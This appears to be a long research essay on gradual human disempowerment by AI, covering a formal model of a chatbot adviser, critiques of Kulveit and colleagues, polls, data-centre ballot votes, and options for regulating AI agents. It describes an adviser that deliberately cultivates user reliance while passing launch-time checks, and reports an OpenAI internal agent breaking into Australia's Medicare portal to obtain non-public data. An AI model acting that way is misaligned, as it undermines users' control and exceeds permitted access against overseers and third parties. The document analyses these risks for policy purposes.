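Suppose the adviser cultivates in the first round. It gives up 0.1 of approval and gains 0.01 in each later round, with each round counting for 5 percent less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains add up to about 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 it gave up. One more round brings them to about 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore never to cultivate in a 15-round session but to do so in a 16-round one, even though only the expected length of the session has changed.

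If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser cultivates it at the start and stops when there is too little left to gain, which may be very late. With h and c both at 0.1, an adviser with g = 0.6 stops once reliance reaches one-third, while one with g = 0.9 continues until reliance reaches eight-ninths.

### What a check at launch would miss

Suppose a tester examines this adviser before its release. Nobody relies on it yet, so e = 0 and its advice changes nothing. The tester could also require that no message move the user's behavior by more than her current reliance allows, but every message in the model passes that test automatically. The adviser can then raise e over many conversations that each look harmless. Oberman proves that no limit on reliance at launch can guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last.

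He examines two other safeguards. A ceiling on reliance that the adviser can't raise limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Resetting the relationship often enough, as in the fifteen-round sessions, removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither safeguard undoes decisions that the advice has already steered. The ceiling also restricts good advice, and resetting discards useful memory of the user.

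Resets are harder in practice than they look in the model, because a company can delete what a chatbot remembers about someone but not her habit of trusting it. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance return to a level above zero after a reset, and he notes that a trusting user could still be heavily influenced within a single session.

### What the model assumes and leaves out

Oberman calls his equation "deliberately a caricature". He didn't estimate h or d from real users, so the equation can't be used to predict how fast anyone will come to rely on a chatbot, or to tell whether a round is closer to a single message or a month of use. He also assumes that reliance raises approval. The ratings of Claude and the flattery experiments make that plausible, but neither shows that a person's approval rises as their reliance grows over months.

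The results about cultivation describe an adviser that optimally pursues long-run approval, which present chatbots may not do. Training a chatbot on ratings of separate conversations rewards it less for building a relationship with the user, and Anthropic's preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers. Even without such a strategy, however, a chatbot could build reliance because people like useful or flattering answers and come back for more.

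The user in the model either follows the advice or does what she would have done without it. A real user might notice that the suggested route avoids the highway, guess that traffic there is heavy, and pick a third route. The model also treats reliance as a single number, although a person may trust a chatbot for recipes but not for marriage advice. The user's wants stay fixed, so the model covers people who find it hard to do without a product but not people whose wants have changed.

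It also leaves out loss of skill, since the driver's sense of direction never gets worse, however long she goes without using it. If it did, she would be worse off whenever she ignored the advice, and resetting her reliance to zero would not bring the skill back. The Polish colonoscopy figures suggest this may be a real omission.

The user in the model never complains, compares rivals or decides to cut back, so the model can't be used to test whether reliance weakens resistance. GPT-4o's users complained loudly, but they wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI thought some of them relied on it too much.

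Oberman counts growing reliance on a chatbot as a loss of control even if the advice is always good, because the user becomes less able to protect herself if it turns bad. He also counts the chatbot's help as a benefit. Many of the people who protested in 2025 had been happy with GPT-4o's advice, but they were hurt because they had come to depend on a model that OpenAI could change or remove whenever it chose.

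## What voluntary adoption adds to the argument for gradual disempowerment

The driver in Oberman's model stops choosing her own route because the advice is good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state in a similarly undramatic way, even if no AI system tried to seize power. In the paper's account, most of the pressure comes from competition between companies and between governments. But people's own choices of AI products also play a part, and may help to explain why opposition could come late.

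### Why institutions serve people

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. They can pay for it because someone pays them for their own work. Nobody in this chain has to care about the person drinking the coffee. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they think that the economy, culture and states are fairly well aligned today. Their argument has six steps:

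1. This alignment is not automatic. Markets, for example, still sustain human trafficking.
2. People maintain it in two ways. They steer deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need their labor and thought, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content.
3. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike has little force against an employer who can do without the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.
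4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion, and so grow richer.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to secure food and shelter.

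A follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, summarizes the core idea. Institutions serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them, so institutions will probably serve them less well once human thinking stops being useful.

The state is the clearest example. Rulers have needed taxes, officials and soldiers, and their need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might not do.

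Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and consume much of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The paper's own figures show little sign that this process has begun, since labor's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century.

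### Who would adopt AI, and why

Kulveit and colleagues list ten reasons for adoption. The last column of this table adds who would mainly make each decision.

| Area | Reason to adopt AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to faster rivals | Companies |
| Economy | AI can be copied and works without rest | Companies and investors |
| Economy | Taxes and labor rules apply to human workers but mostly not to AI | Companies |
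| Economy | Training people seems wasteful for tasks that AI may soon do | Companies and individuals |
| Culture | AI offers patience, affection and teaching that people find hard to get from one another | Individuals |
| Culture | People have not yet learned to recognize new dangers, such as very charming digital partners | Individuals |
| Culture | Staying out becomes costly once much of social life runs through AI | Individuals |
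| State | Countries that rely on people fall behind their rivals | Governments |
| State | AI makes administration faster and cheaper | Governments |
| State | AI does not take bribes or build a power base of its own, if the government can control it | Governments |

Individuals make the decision in the three cultural cases and share it in one economic case, so consumer products offer evidence about less than half of the listed cases. That evidence is fairly direct. GPT-4o's most devoted users valued its warmth, and students stayed on Instagram because their friends were there.

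### How a purchase can replace a neighbor

People help steer the economy through what they buy, but their purchases can also replace human workers with AI. Suppose each resident of a small town pays one neighbor $200 a month for a service such as tutoring or bookkeeping, and earns $200 a month from another. A company then offers an AI that does these jobs equally well for $20 a month. A resident who switches saves $180 a month, and the neighbor she used to pay loses $200. Once everyone has switched, each resident is $20 a month worse off, because the $180 saved doesn't cover the $200 in lost income.

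Each resident is then $20 a month worse off but has the working hours back, and many people would gladly accept that. But the switch also changes who depends on whom. Before it, a tutor could stop teaching if the town treated her badly, and her pupils' parents would notice. Now the residents depend on the company, which needs only the $20 from them.

The outcome depends on what the residents do with their free hours. After earlier waves of automation, workers moved into other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it might do the new jobs too. If it doesn't, the residents will find something else to sell to one another, and the town will be better off.

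All of this can happen without the residents being careless or deceived. From each sale, the company learns that a customer wants cheap tutoring, but not whether she would rather live in a town where her neighbors could still earn a living from teaching. She could express that preference by voting, but not through any single purchase. Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked students about quitting TikTok by themselves and, separately, about everyone quitting.

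The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, is more optimistic about consumers. It argues that people whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, while people who use AI well will prosper and others will copy them. Consumers would thus correct the culture even if AI produced most of it. This is plausible for products that people can give up even if others keep using them. It is less convincing for social media, where a teenager may see that a friend is happier offline and still not want to be the next to leave.

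### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that an attempt to protect people in one area can fail because of pressure from another. Citizens might ask the state to protect their wages, for instance, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have money to lobby against this. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

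That answer is about why people might fail to stop the process after noticing it. The history of consumer technology suggests another reason, which is that voluntary adoption gives opponents no single act of imposition to unite against. Dutch senators had a vote on the compulsory smart meter, but no government is likely to ask a parliament whether people should hand over tutoring, letter writing and companionship to AI. People can do that one subscription at a time. By the time the effects are obvious, many users may also want to defend the product, as GPT-4o's users did.

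The lack of a formal decision seems to delay opposition more than prevent it. General Motors faced opposition only after a newspaper investigation, and Ring's largest backlash followed its own commercial. Companies often provoke opposition by accident when they advertise, change or withdraw a product, but only after the product has spread.

People might also notice that they are handing over control and approve of it. The Alignment Forum critique argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish, closed-minded or incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people also need a way to change course if the decisions get worse.

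### Competition between companies and states

Companies adopt AI voluntarily in that no law requires it, but one that refuses may go out of business, whereas a household that gives up its smart speaker loses only minor conveniences such as a kitchen timer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how companies under that pressure could come to depend on AI. AI first writes emails and handles paperwork, then runs departments, and eventually manages supply chains too complex for any person to follow. Control passes to it through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". That phrase could also describe how households adopt doorbell cameras, but they do so for convenience rather than out of fear of a competitor.

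Experts also rate competition as a serious risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition and dangerous AI capabilities tied for the highest average severity over the next five years, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic results if companies and governments added no further safeguards. However, the question was about AI developers and states that race to release unsafe systems, not about an accounting firm that replaces its staff with AI to keep up with competitors.

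Studies of smart speakers and doorbells can't show how a company or an army behaves under such pressure. They are also weak evidence about workers, whose employers can impose AI on them. If control aversion extends to the workplace, the argument for gradual disempowerment relies most heavily on imposed adoption, the kind people are most inclined to resist.

### Jedlička's case for expecting conflict

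The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks writers on gradual disempowerment have largely left out this resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he objects that their scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of human influence leads to the next. Societies also produce feedback in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized revolt. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s.

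He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on its use, a few people have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the weavers were.

Jedlička also draws on reactance, the psychological response to threatened freedom that underlies control aversion. People who feel that AI watches them or tells them what to do may rebel against it, while others become attached to it and defend it. He imagines two political camps forming. "AI-loyalists" would include people whose jobs or businesses depend on AI, and their opponents would include people who had lost work or independence to it.

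Expectations also matter in his account. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction about AI could instead prevent what it predicts, because people who expect to lose control may act early enough to keep it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in social life caused by people's expectations of an AI breakthrough, possibly before the breakthrough itself. He also expects the outcome to vary between countries. The European Union might absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger protections for workers.

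The direct effects of the machine breaking were often short-lived, and he accepts that a government could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. He also thinks gradual disempowerment could proceed much as those who warn of it describe for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His paper doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* already contains part of a reply. It discusses whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, and describes protest and revolution as a last resort that has restrained governments. It argues that AI could remove this restraint by helping the authorities predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička knows this passage but considers it too brief. He has a point, since the passage describes a state that already has powerful AI and does not explain how people would let it reach that stage without resisting.

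Voluntary adoption partly explains why people might not resist. Reactance requires people to feel that someone is taking away a freedom, and a person who chose an AI companion may not feel that. She may be closer to Jedlička's loyalists. The explanation doesn't apply to workers whose employers have replaced them with AI, so Jedlička's criticism is stronger for the workplace than for products people bring into their homes.

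Jedlička makes the same criticism of the AI researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose "accumulative" account of AI risk describes separate, less severe harms slowly wearing down a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. According to Jedlička, these harms include manipulation by AI assistants, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending, in which institutions may keep working efficiently but no longer need people.

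Consumer products could easily contribute to the harms Kasirzadeh lists, because each customer may accept a small loss of privacy, and these losses add up across a country. Her account also leaves more room for resistance, since people have more to complain about when society is visibly getting worse than when everything runs smoothly.

### Would everyone lose power?

Another objection is that some people would stay in charge. The Alignment Forum critique points out that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. They could have AI invest their money and buy whatever culture they liked. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The more likely result would then be extreme power for a small group. The critique estimates that everyone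 losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is roughly a tenth as likely as such a concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied with two historical examples in a podcast interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings likewise went from absolute rulers to figureheads. These examples show that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee control of the new ones. But the aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, so the examples don't show that people could lose power without other people gaining it.

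For most customers of AI companies, the difference would be small. They would lose influence in either case.

The critique also tries to construct the most convincing version of the argument it attacks, and customers play a large part in it. In this version, companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, because customers prefer them. Truthful assistants remain available, but most people dismiss their warnings as an attack on their way of life. Those who do worry avoid working in AI, so they gradually lose ground to those who don't. Competition still matters, but companies compete to give people what they want. The experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that the first step is realistic, but the later steps, in which a whole society loses interest in the truth about its future, are speculation.

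### Using the chatbot and voting against the data center

In September, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The same month, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults about AI. Sixty-four percent thought it was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast.

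These figures are compatible. Most of OpenAI's users live outside the United States, and people can use AI every day and still want limits on it, just as drivers can support speed limits. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), respondents did not say they wanted to give up AI. About half thought the government should treat technological innovation as a high priority, and about eight in ten thought it should do so for keeping AI under human control.

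The poll casts doubt on the idea that popular products make people stop worrying about the technology. But it can't show whether using a chatbot changes anyone's mind, because it did not follow the same people over time.

Worried voters also had no obvious party to turn to. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

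Voters did have a clear choice on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On November 3, 2026, 41 local measures in 10 states proposed restrictions on building them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Many people evidently accept AI products but, at least in these places, oppose the buildings those products need.

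One explanation, consistent with the pattern in consumer technology, is that a household can decline a chatbot but not a data center next door. A data center also needs a site, so opponents know where it will stand and which officials to pressure. Like the Dutch smart meter, it gives them a decision to oppose.

The results also have simpler explanations. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers have fought this battle for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use, local control and the rapid growth of AI. In Texas, some resentment was about money. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the state's sales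 tax exemption for data centers could cost $3.3 billion, and quotes an organizer who said that rural voters had connected such giveaways with the closing of their schools.

A vote against a data center is also an easy way to oppose AI. A town that blocks one may lose some tax revenue and construction work, but its residents can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. A vote to ban chatbots would be a much better test of whether people wanted to give them up. The 41 places were not typical either, since restrictions are most likely to reach the ballot where people already object.

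If these towns would have voted the same way on a warehouse or factory that used as much electricity and water, the votes were about having a large industrial neighbor and would be weak evidence of how residents view AI. If voters were much harsher on data centers, concern about AI itself would be a better explanation.

Whatever the motives, the votes are an example of the feedback that Jedlička thinks is missing. AI's growth harmed or annoyed people, they organized, and building data centers became harder. In Texas the issue also reached statewide politics. Ruddock reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for an end to the tax exemption. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had demanded a pause on new data centers. Voters had many other reasons to choose them, and builders may move to friendlier places. But AI's spread in the United States has already met organized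 opposition, so a scenario that assumes none is inaccurate there.

### When a large loss becomes permanent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term direction and has no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not meet the second condition, and neither does a temporary handover of decisions, however large.

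They separate the two conditions with two quantities. *H* is the influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a strong say. *Q* is the probability that they will keep or regain a meaningful say in the long run. A society that has handed most decisions to AI but can still vote to take them back has a low *H* and may have a high *Q*. Another might have a higher *H* today while dismantling the institutions it would need to recover. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity, but the distinction shows why counts of chatbot users can't settle the question, since they provide some evidence of dependence but almost none about whether people could reverse it.

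Several things could keep people from reversing the adoption of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again, and they compare AI to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without enormous harm. If the company in the invented town raises its price to $250, the residents can return to their old arrangement only while some of them still know how to teach.

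*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments, which may lose the experts they need to plan ahead and then find it too expensive to replace them. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss of expertise becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some standard safeguards, but the model is too simple to treat those figures as forecasts.

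The most serious possibility follows from the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People who lost influence in the past could often still withhold something, such as their labor, their taxes or their willingness to fight. If institutions needed none of these, a public that noticed the problem late would have much less to bargain with. Whether opposition succeeded would then depend on its timing, since people can strike while employers still need workers, but objecting twenty years later might achieve nothing.

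Voluntary adoption could make the loss of human influence permanent by delaying opposition until it is too late, but it seems unlikely to do so by itself. A widely used consumer product can still be easier to remove than an automated army or tax system. TikTok became unavailable across the United States in one evening, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o despite protests. Neither product had taken away the power of legislatures, courts or companies to act.

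Consumer adoption would matter more if it weakened people's ability to use the means of influence they still have. Voting is the most important of these, and some Americans already consult AI about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent had used AI or planned to in order to learn about a candidate or an issue in the November election, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. A chatbot can inform a voter as well as a newspaper can, and perhaps better. The risk would grow if most voters came to rely on the same few assistants and stopped checking what they were told, particularly about how much power to give AI companies.

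## When to regulate AI agents

Unlike the adviser in Oberman's model, an AI agent can act for its user, for example by booking a table, paying a bill or writing to a landlord. Few people use agents so far. Legislators could still regulate agents before most households depend on them, but they would have little evidence about how agents affect their users.

### Who uses agents in late 2026

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults. Eight percent used agents and 18 percent thought agents were a good idea, but 40 percent would hand over at least one everyday task to an agent. Chatbots are much more widely used, with 42 percent of American adults using them to search for information in February (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

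The 40 percent includes anyone who picked at least one task from a list. Booking a restaurant was the most popular task, at 12 percent, followed by buying groceries at 11 percent. Only 5 percent would let an agent buy a car. The survey's publisher, the public relations firm Channel V Media, helps companies get noticed by AI systems, so it gains if its clients think agents matter. It also reported current use as 7 percent in an email to journalists but 8 percent in its press release.

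People's answers depend heavily on the question. According to YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 28 percent of Americans would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, but 55 percent definitely would not let it represent them in a legal dispute. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers a survey in which one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The same survey found that 74 percent trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, which is hard to reconcile with the 18 percent of Americans who think agents are a good idea.

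The largest technology companies offer agents as additions to products people already have. Rijo reports that Google's AI Mode began booking restaurant tables for Americans in November 2025 and for British users in April 2026. In August 2026, ChatGPT gained table booking through Yelp, and Google Maps gained food ordering. Amazon's Alexa+ also books and shops. Other agents do office work, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which came out in January 2026 and reads and edits files in folders its user chooses.

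The access an agent needs depends on the task. Booking a table takes little more than a name, a time and a phone number, while ordering groceries requires a way to pay. An agent that answers its user's email needs access to her mailbox, which could also let it into most of her other accounts, because they send their password-reset links there. She may have a sensible reason for each permission she grants without ever deciding to give one company all of them.

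### What would make an agent hard to give up

As with Alexa+, an agent's memory makes it harder to replace. A user can tell a new agent about her nut allergy in a sentence, but she may not remember two years of small corrections about how she writes to her sister or which hotels she disliked. The UK's four digital regulators, who work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, wrote in *The future of agentic AI* that the risk of users being unlikely to switch provider "could be significant". The law firm Pinsent Masons notes similar warnings about lock-in and manipulation in research by one of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

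A user who has linked her mail, calendar, bank and four shops to one agent might need only half an hour to give a new agent the same seven permissions, but any of those companies can refuse to let it in. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon has security reasons to object to outside agents, and it also sells its own assistant.

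The biggest obstacle to giving up an AI agent could be other people's use of them. Suppose a clinic posts cancelled appointments online at midnight and patients' agents take them within seconds. A patient who phones at nine finds none left. She needs an agent too, even if she and most other patients would prefer that everyone phoned. This would be a product market trap like the one that keeps some students on TikTok.

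Shops do not seem to be near that point. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers notice agents visiting their sites but can't tell which visits lead to purchases. A shop that doesn't know how much it earns from agents has little reason to close its ordinary checkout.

Agents can also make it easier to leave other products. According to *Custobots and consumer law*, by the law firm Linklaters, they could point out subscriptions that a customer no longer uses, warn her before a price rise and switch her to another provider. An agent might therefore help a customer leave her energy company while making it harder for her to leave the agent's maker.

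### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the problem that legislators face here. While a technology is new, they can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow", because people and other technologies have adapted to it. One of his examples is the car. A British royal commission that studied cars in the 1900s worried most about the dust they raised from untarred roads.

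Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to choose policies and technologies they could correct later, where mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to fix. This advice gets less attention than the dilemma, but it is more useful to lawmakers.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma rests on three assumptions: that a technology has distinct early and late stages, that people can know little about its effects early on, and that somebody has the power to control it at that point. All three are doubtful for agents. Companies add agents to products that hundreds of millions of people already use, so an agent can be new and widespread at once. Some harms are easy to foresee, since a program that reads email and makes payments is an obvious target for fraud. A single parliament may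 have little power over a foreign company at any stage.

In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, and found people working out what privacy meant as they talked about the device. They argue that new technologies can change the values by which people judge them. If so, a legislator who waits ten years for evidence about agents would learn more about their effects, but partly from users who no longer mind an agent reading their mail. Huxley feared this change in wants, though the new standards might also be better.

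Regulating a technology can become easier with time. A scandal can unite people who had no reason to act before, as one did against General Motors, and the Dutch smart meter was easier to make compulsory once most homes had one. Whether a legislature loses its chance to act by waiting therefore depends on the technology, and a simple calculation can show how much this matters.

### The cost of waiting in numbers

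Suppose that agents will cause harm worth 100 with probability *p*, and that a rule would prevent it. If the legislature adopts the rule now, the rule causes a loss of 10 whether or not the harm would have happened. That loss includes the value of the useful things that agents could no longer do.

If the legislature waits, it pays nothing unless the harm appears. If it does appear, people suffer 20 of harm before the legislature can respond. The rule then passes with probability *q* and still costs 10, for a total of 30. If entrenchment stops the rule from passing, people suffer the full 100. The average cost of waiting is therefore

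p × [30q + 100(1 − q)] = p × (100 − 70q).

Acting now is better if this is more than 10, that is, if p is greater than 10/(100 − 70q). If the legislature would almost certainly still be able to act, with q at 0.9, p has to exceed about 0.27 to justify acting now. If entrenchment would cut q to 0.3, p has to exceed only about 0.13. The threshold is lower in the second case because the legislature has less chance to correct a mistake, even though the harm is no bigger or more likely.

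The legislature could also spend a little now to keep its later options open, for instance by making sure that people can switch agents or do without one. Suppose that this costs 2 and keeps q at 0.9 when it would otherwise fall to 0.3. With p at 0.2, the results are:

| Course | Average cost | Gain over never having the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 20 | 0 |
| Adopt the rule now | 10 | 10 |
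| Wait while q falls to 0.3 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| Spend 2 to keep q at 0.9, then wait | 9.4 | 10.6 |

Spending 2 is the best course if p, the probability of the harm, is between about 0.05 and 0.22. Below that range, waiting is better, and above it, the legislature should adopt the rule at once.

The advantage over acting now is small, however, and depends on spending the 2 well. With p at 0.2, the advantage disappears unless q stays above about 0.86. If the spending kept q at only 0.6, the average cost would be 13.6, and the legislature would have done better to adopt the rule now. A right to switch agents that few people can use in practice would make the legislature feel prepared without keeping q high enough.

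Nobody knows p or q for AI agents. The numbers are useful mainly for separating two disagreements that people often confuse. One person may want rules now because she thinks agents are dangerous, and another because she thinks agents may be impossible to restrict later, even if they are probably safe.

### Measures that keep options open

Six kinds of measure come up most often, and most of them have precedents in other areas of law.

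| Measure | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on default permissions | The user's habit of checking, and a cap on the damage from one mistake | Interruptions, which people may learn to click away |
| Portable memory | The ability to switch agents cheaply | A risk of theft when a detailed file about someone moves, and less reward for building a good memory |
| A guaranteed route without an agent | The ability to give up agents altogether | Shops and offices have to run two systems |
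| No penalty for non-users | A free choice about whether to start | Agent users may have to share the cost of serving everyone else |
| Review dates | The legislature's ability to correct its own rule | Uncertainty for companies, and repeated lobbying |
| Licensing | The government's power to stop a product before it spreads | Delay, and an advantage for companies that can afford the process |

**Default permissions.** An agent could start with permission to read and suggest, and ask before it pays, sends or deletes anything. If it takes 40 actions a day and asks about each one, its user will soon approve every request without reading it. If it asks only about payments over $50 and actions it can't undo, she might see two requests a day and think about both.

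The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies, by default, to process only the personal data needed for each purpose. EU payments law requires banks to ask for two separate proofs of identity for most online payments, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone. Both rules affect agents, though legislators didn't write them with agents in mind. American federal law limits what a customer can lose to unauthorized bank transfers. But a transfer by someone she gave her card or password to usually counts as authorized, and it is unclear how courts would treat an agent she had given the same access.

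**Portable memory.** The GDPR also lets people take the data they have provided to one company and move it to another. This right generally doesn't cover conclusions the company draws from that data. A user could probably take a list of the restaurants her agent had booked, but perhaps not its inference that she prefers quiet ones, which may be more valuable. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts stronger duties on the largest platforms and lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover.

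In the United States, Utah passed a law in 2025 that gives people similar rights over their social media data. Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people send their banking and energy records to accredited companies. In 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents, Australia amended the law to let those companies act for customers too, for example by switching their energy provider, once the government approves that kind of action.

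Laws on cash are a useful model for keeping services open to people who don't use an AI agent. Since 2019 most shops in New Jersey have had to accept cash, and since January 2026 larger grocery and fuel retailers in Australia have had to take it for most everyday purchases. A similar rule could require the clinic in the example to keep some appointments for patients who phone. EU countries also had until June 2026 to introduce a right to reach a human for people who arrange financial services online and would otherwise deal only with a chatbot.

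This measure addresses the trap most directly, because it protects people from having to adopt agents just because others have. It also maintains the staff and habits that a country would need if it later restricted agents. But it is expensive if hardly anyone uses the alternative, and a bank that keeps ten clerks for three callers an hour will eventually question the expense.

**No penalty for non-users.** California's privacy law forbids companies to treat customers worse for using their privacy rights, but allows discounts that reasonably reflect the value of the data. A rule protecting people who don't use AI agents would also have to distinguish discounts from penalties, which is hard. If a shop charges $95 for an order from an agent and $100 for one by phone, whether the difference is a discount or a penalty depends on which price is considered normal. A regulator could allow the difference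 if a phone order really costs the shop $5 more, and forbid it if the shop is just trying to move people to agents. Bans on using disclosed data, such as those for genetic information, go further because they remove any benefit from disclosing it.

**Review dates.** The EU has to review the Digital Markets Act every three years, and Australia's law on social media age limits requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. An expiry date is stronger but doesn't guarantee that legislators will reconsider the law. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. Reviews also need evidence, and someone has to start collecting it early. Companies could report how often users change or refuse what an agent proposes. A steady fall would be a rough sign of growing reliance, though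 it could also mean the agents had improved.

**Licensing.** None of the EU, the United States and Australia requires a general license to offer a consumer agent. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, doesn't mention agents by name, but it requires companies to check AI systems before selling them for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for makers of advanced AI. Australia came closer to such a system in November 2026, after an incident unrelated to consumers.

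### The Medicare breach and Australia's change of course

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

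The delay in reporting the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

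Before this, the Australian government had preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* calls established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) complained in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government's plan contained little more than a single point on safety, and noted that the government had dropped its own proposal for an expert advisory body.

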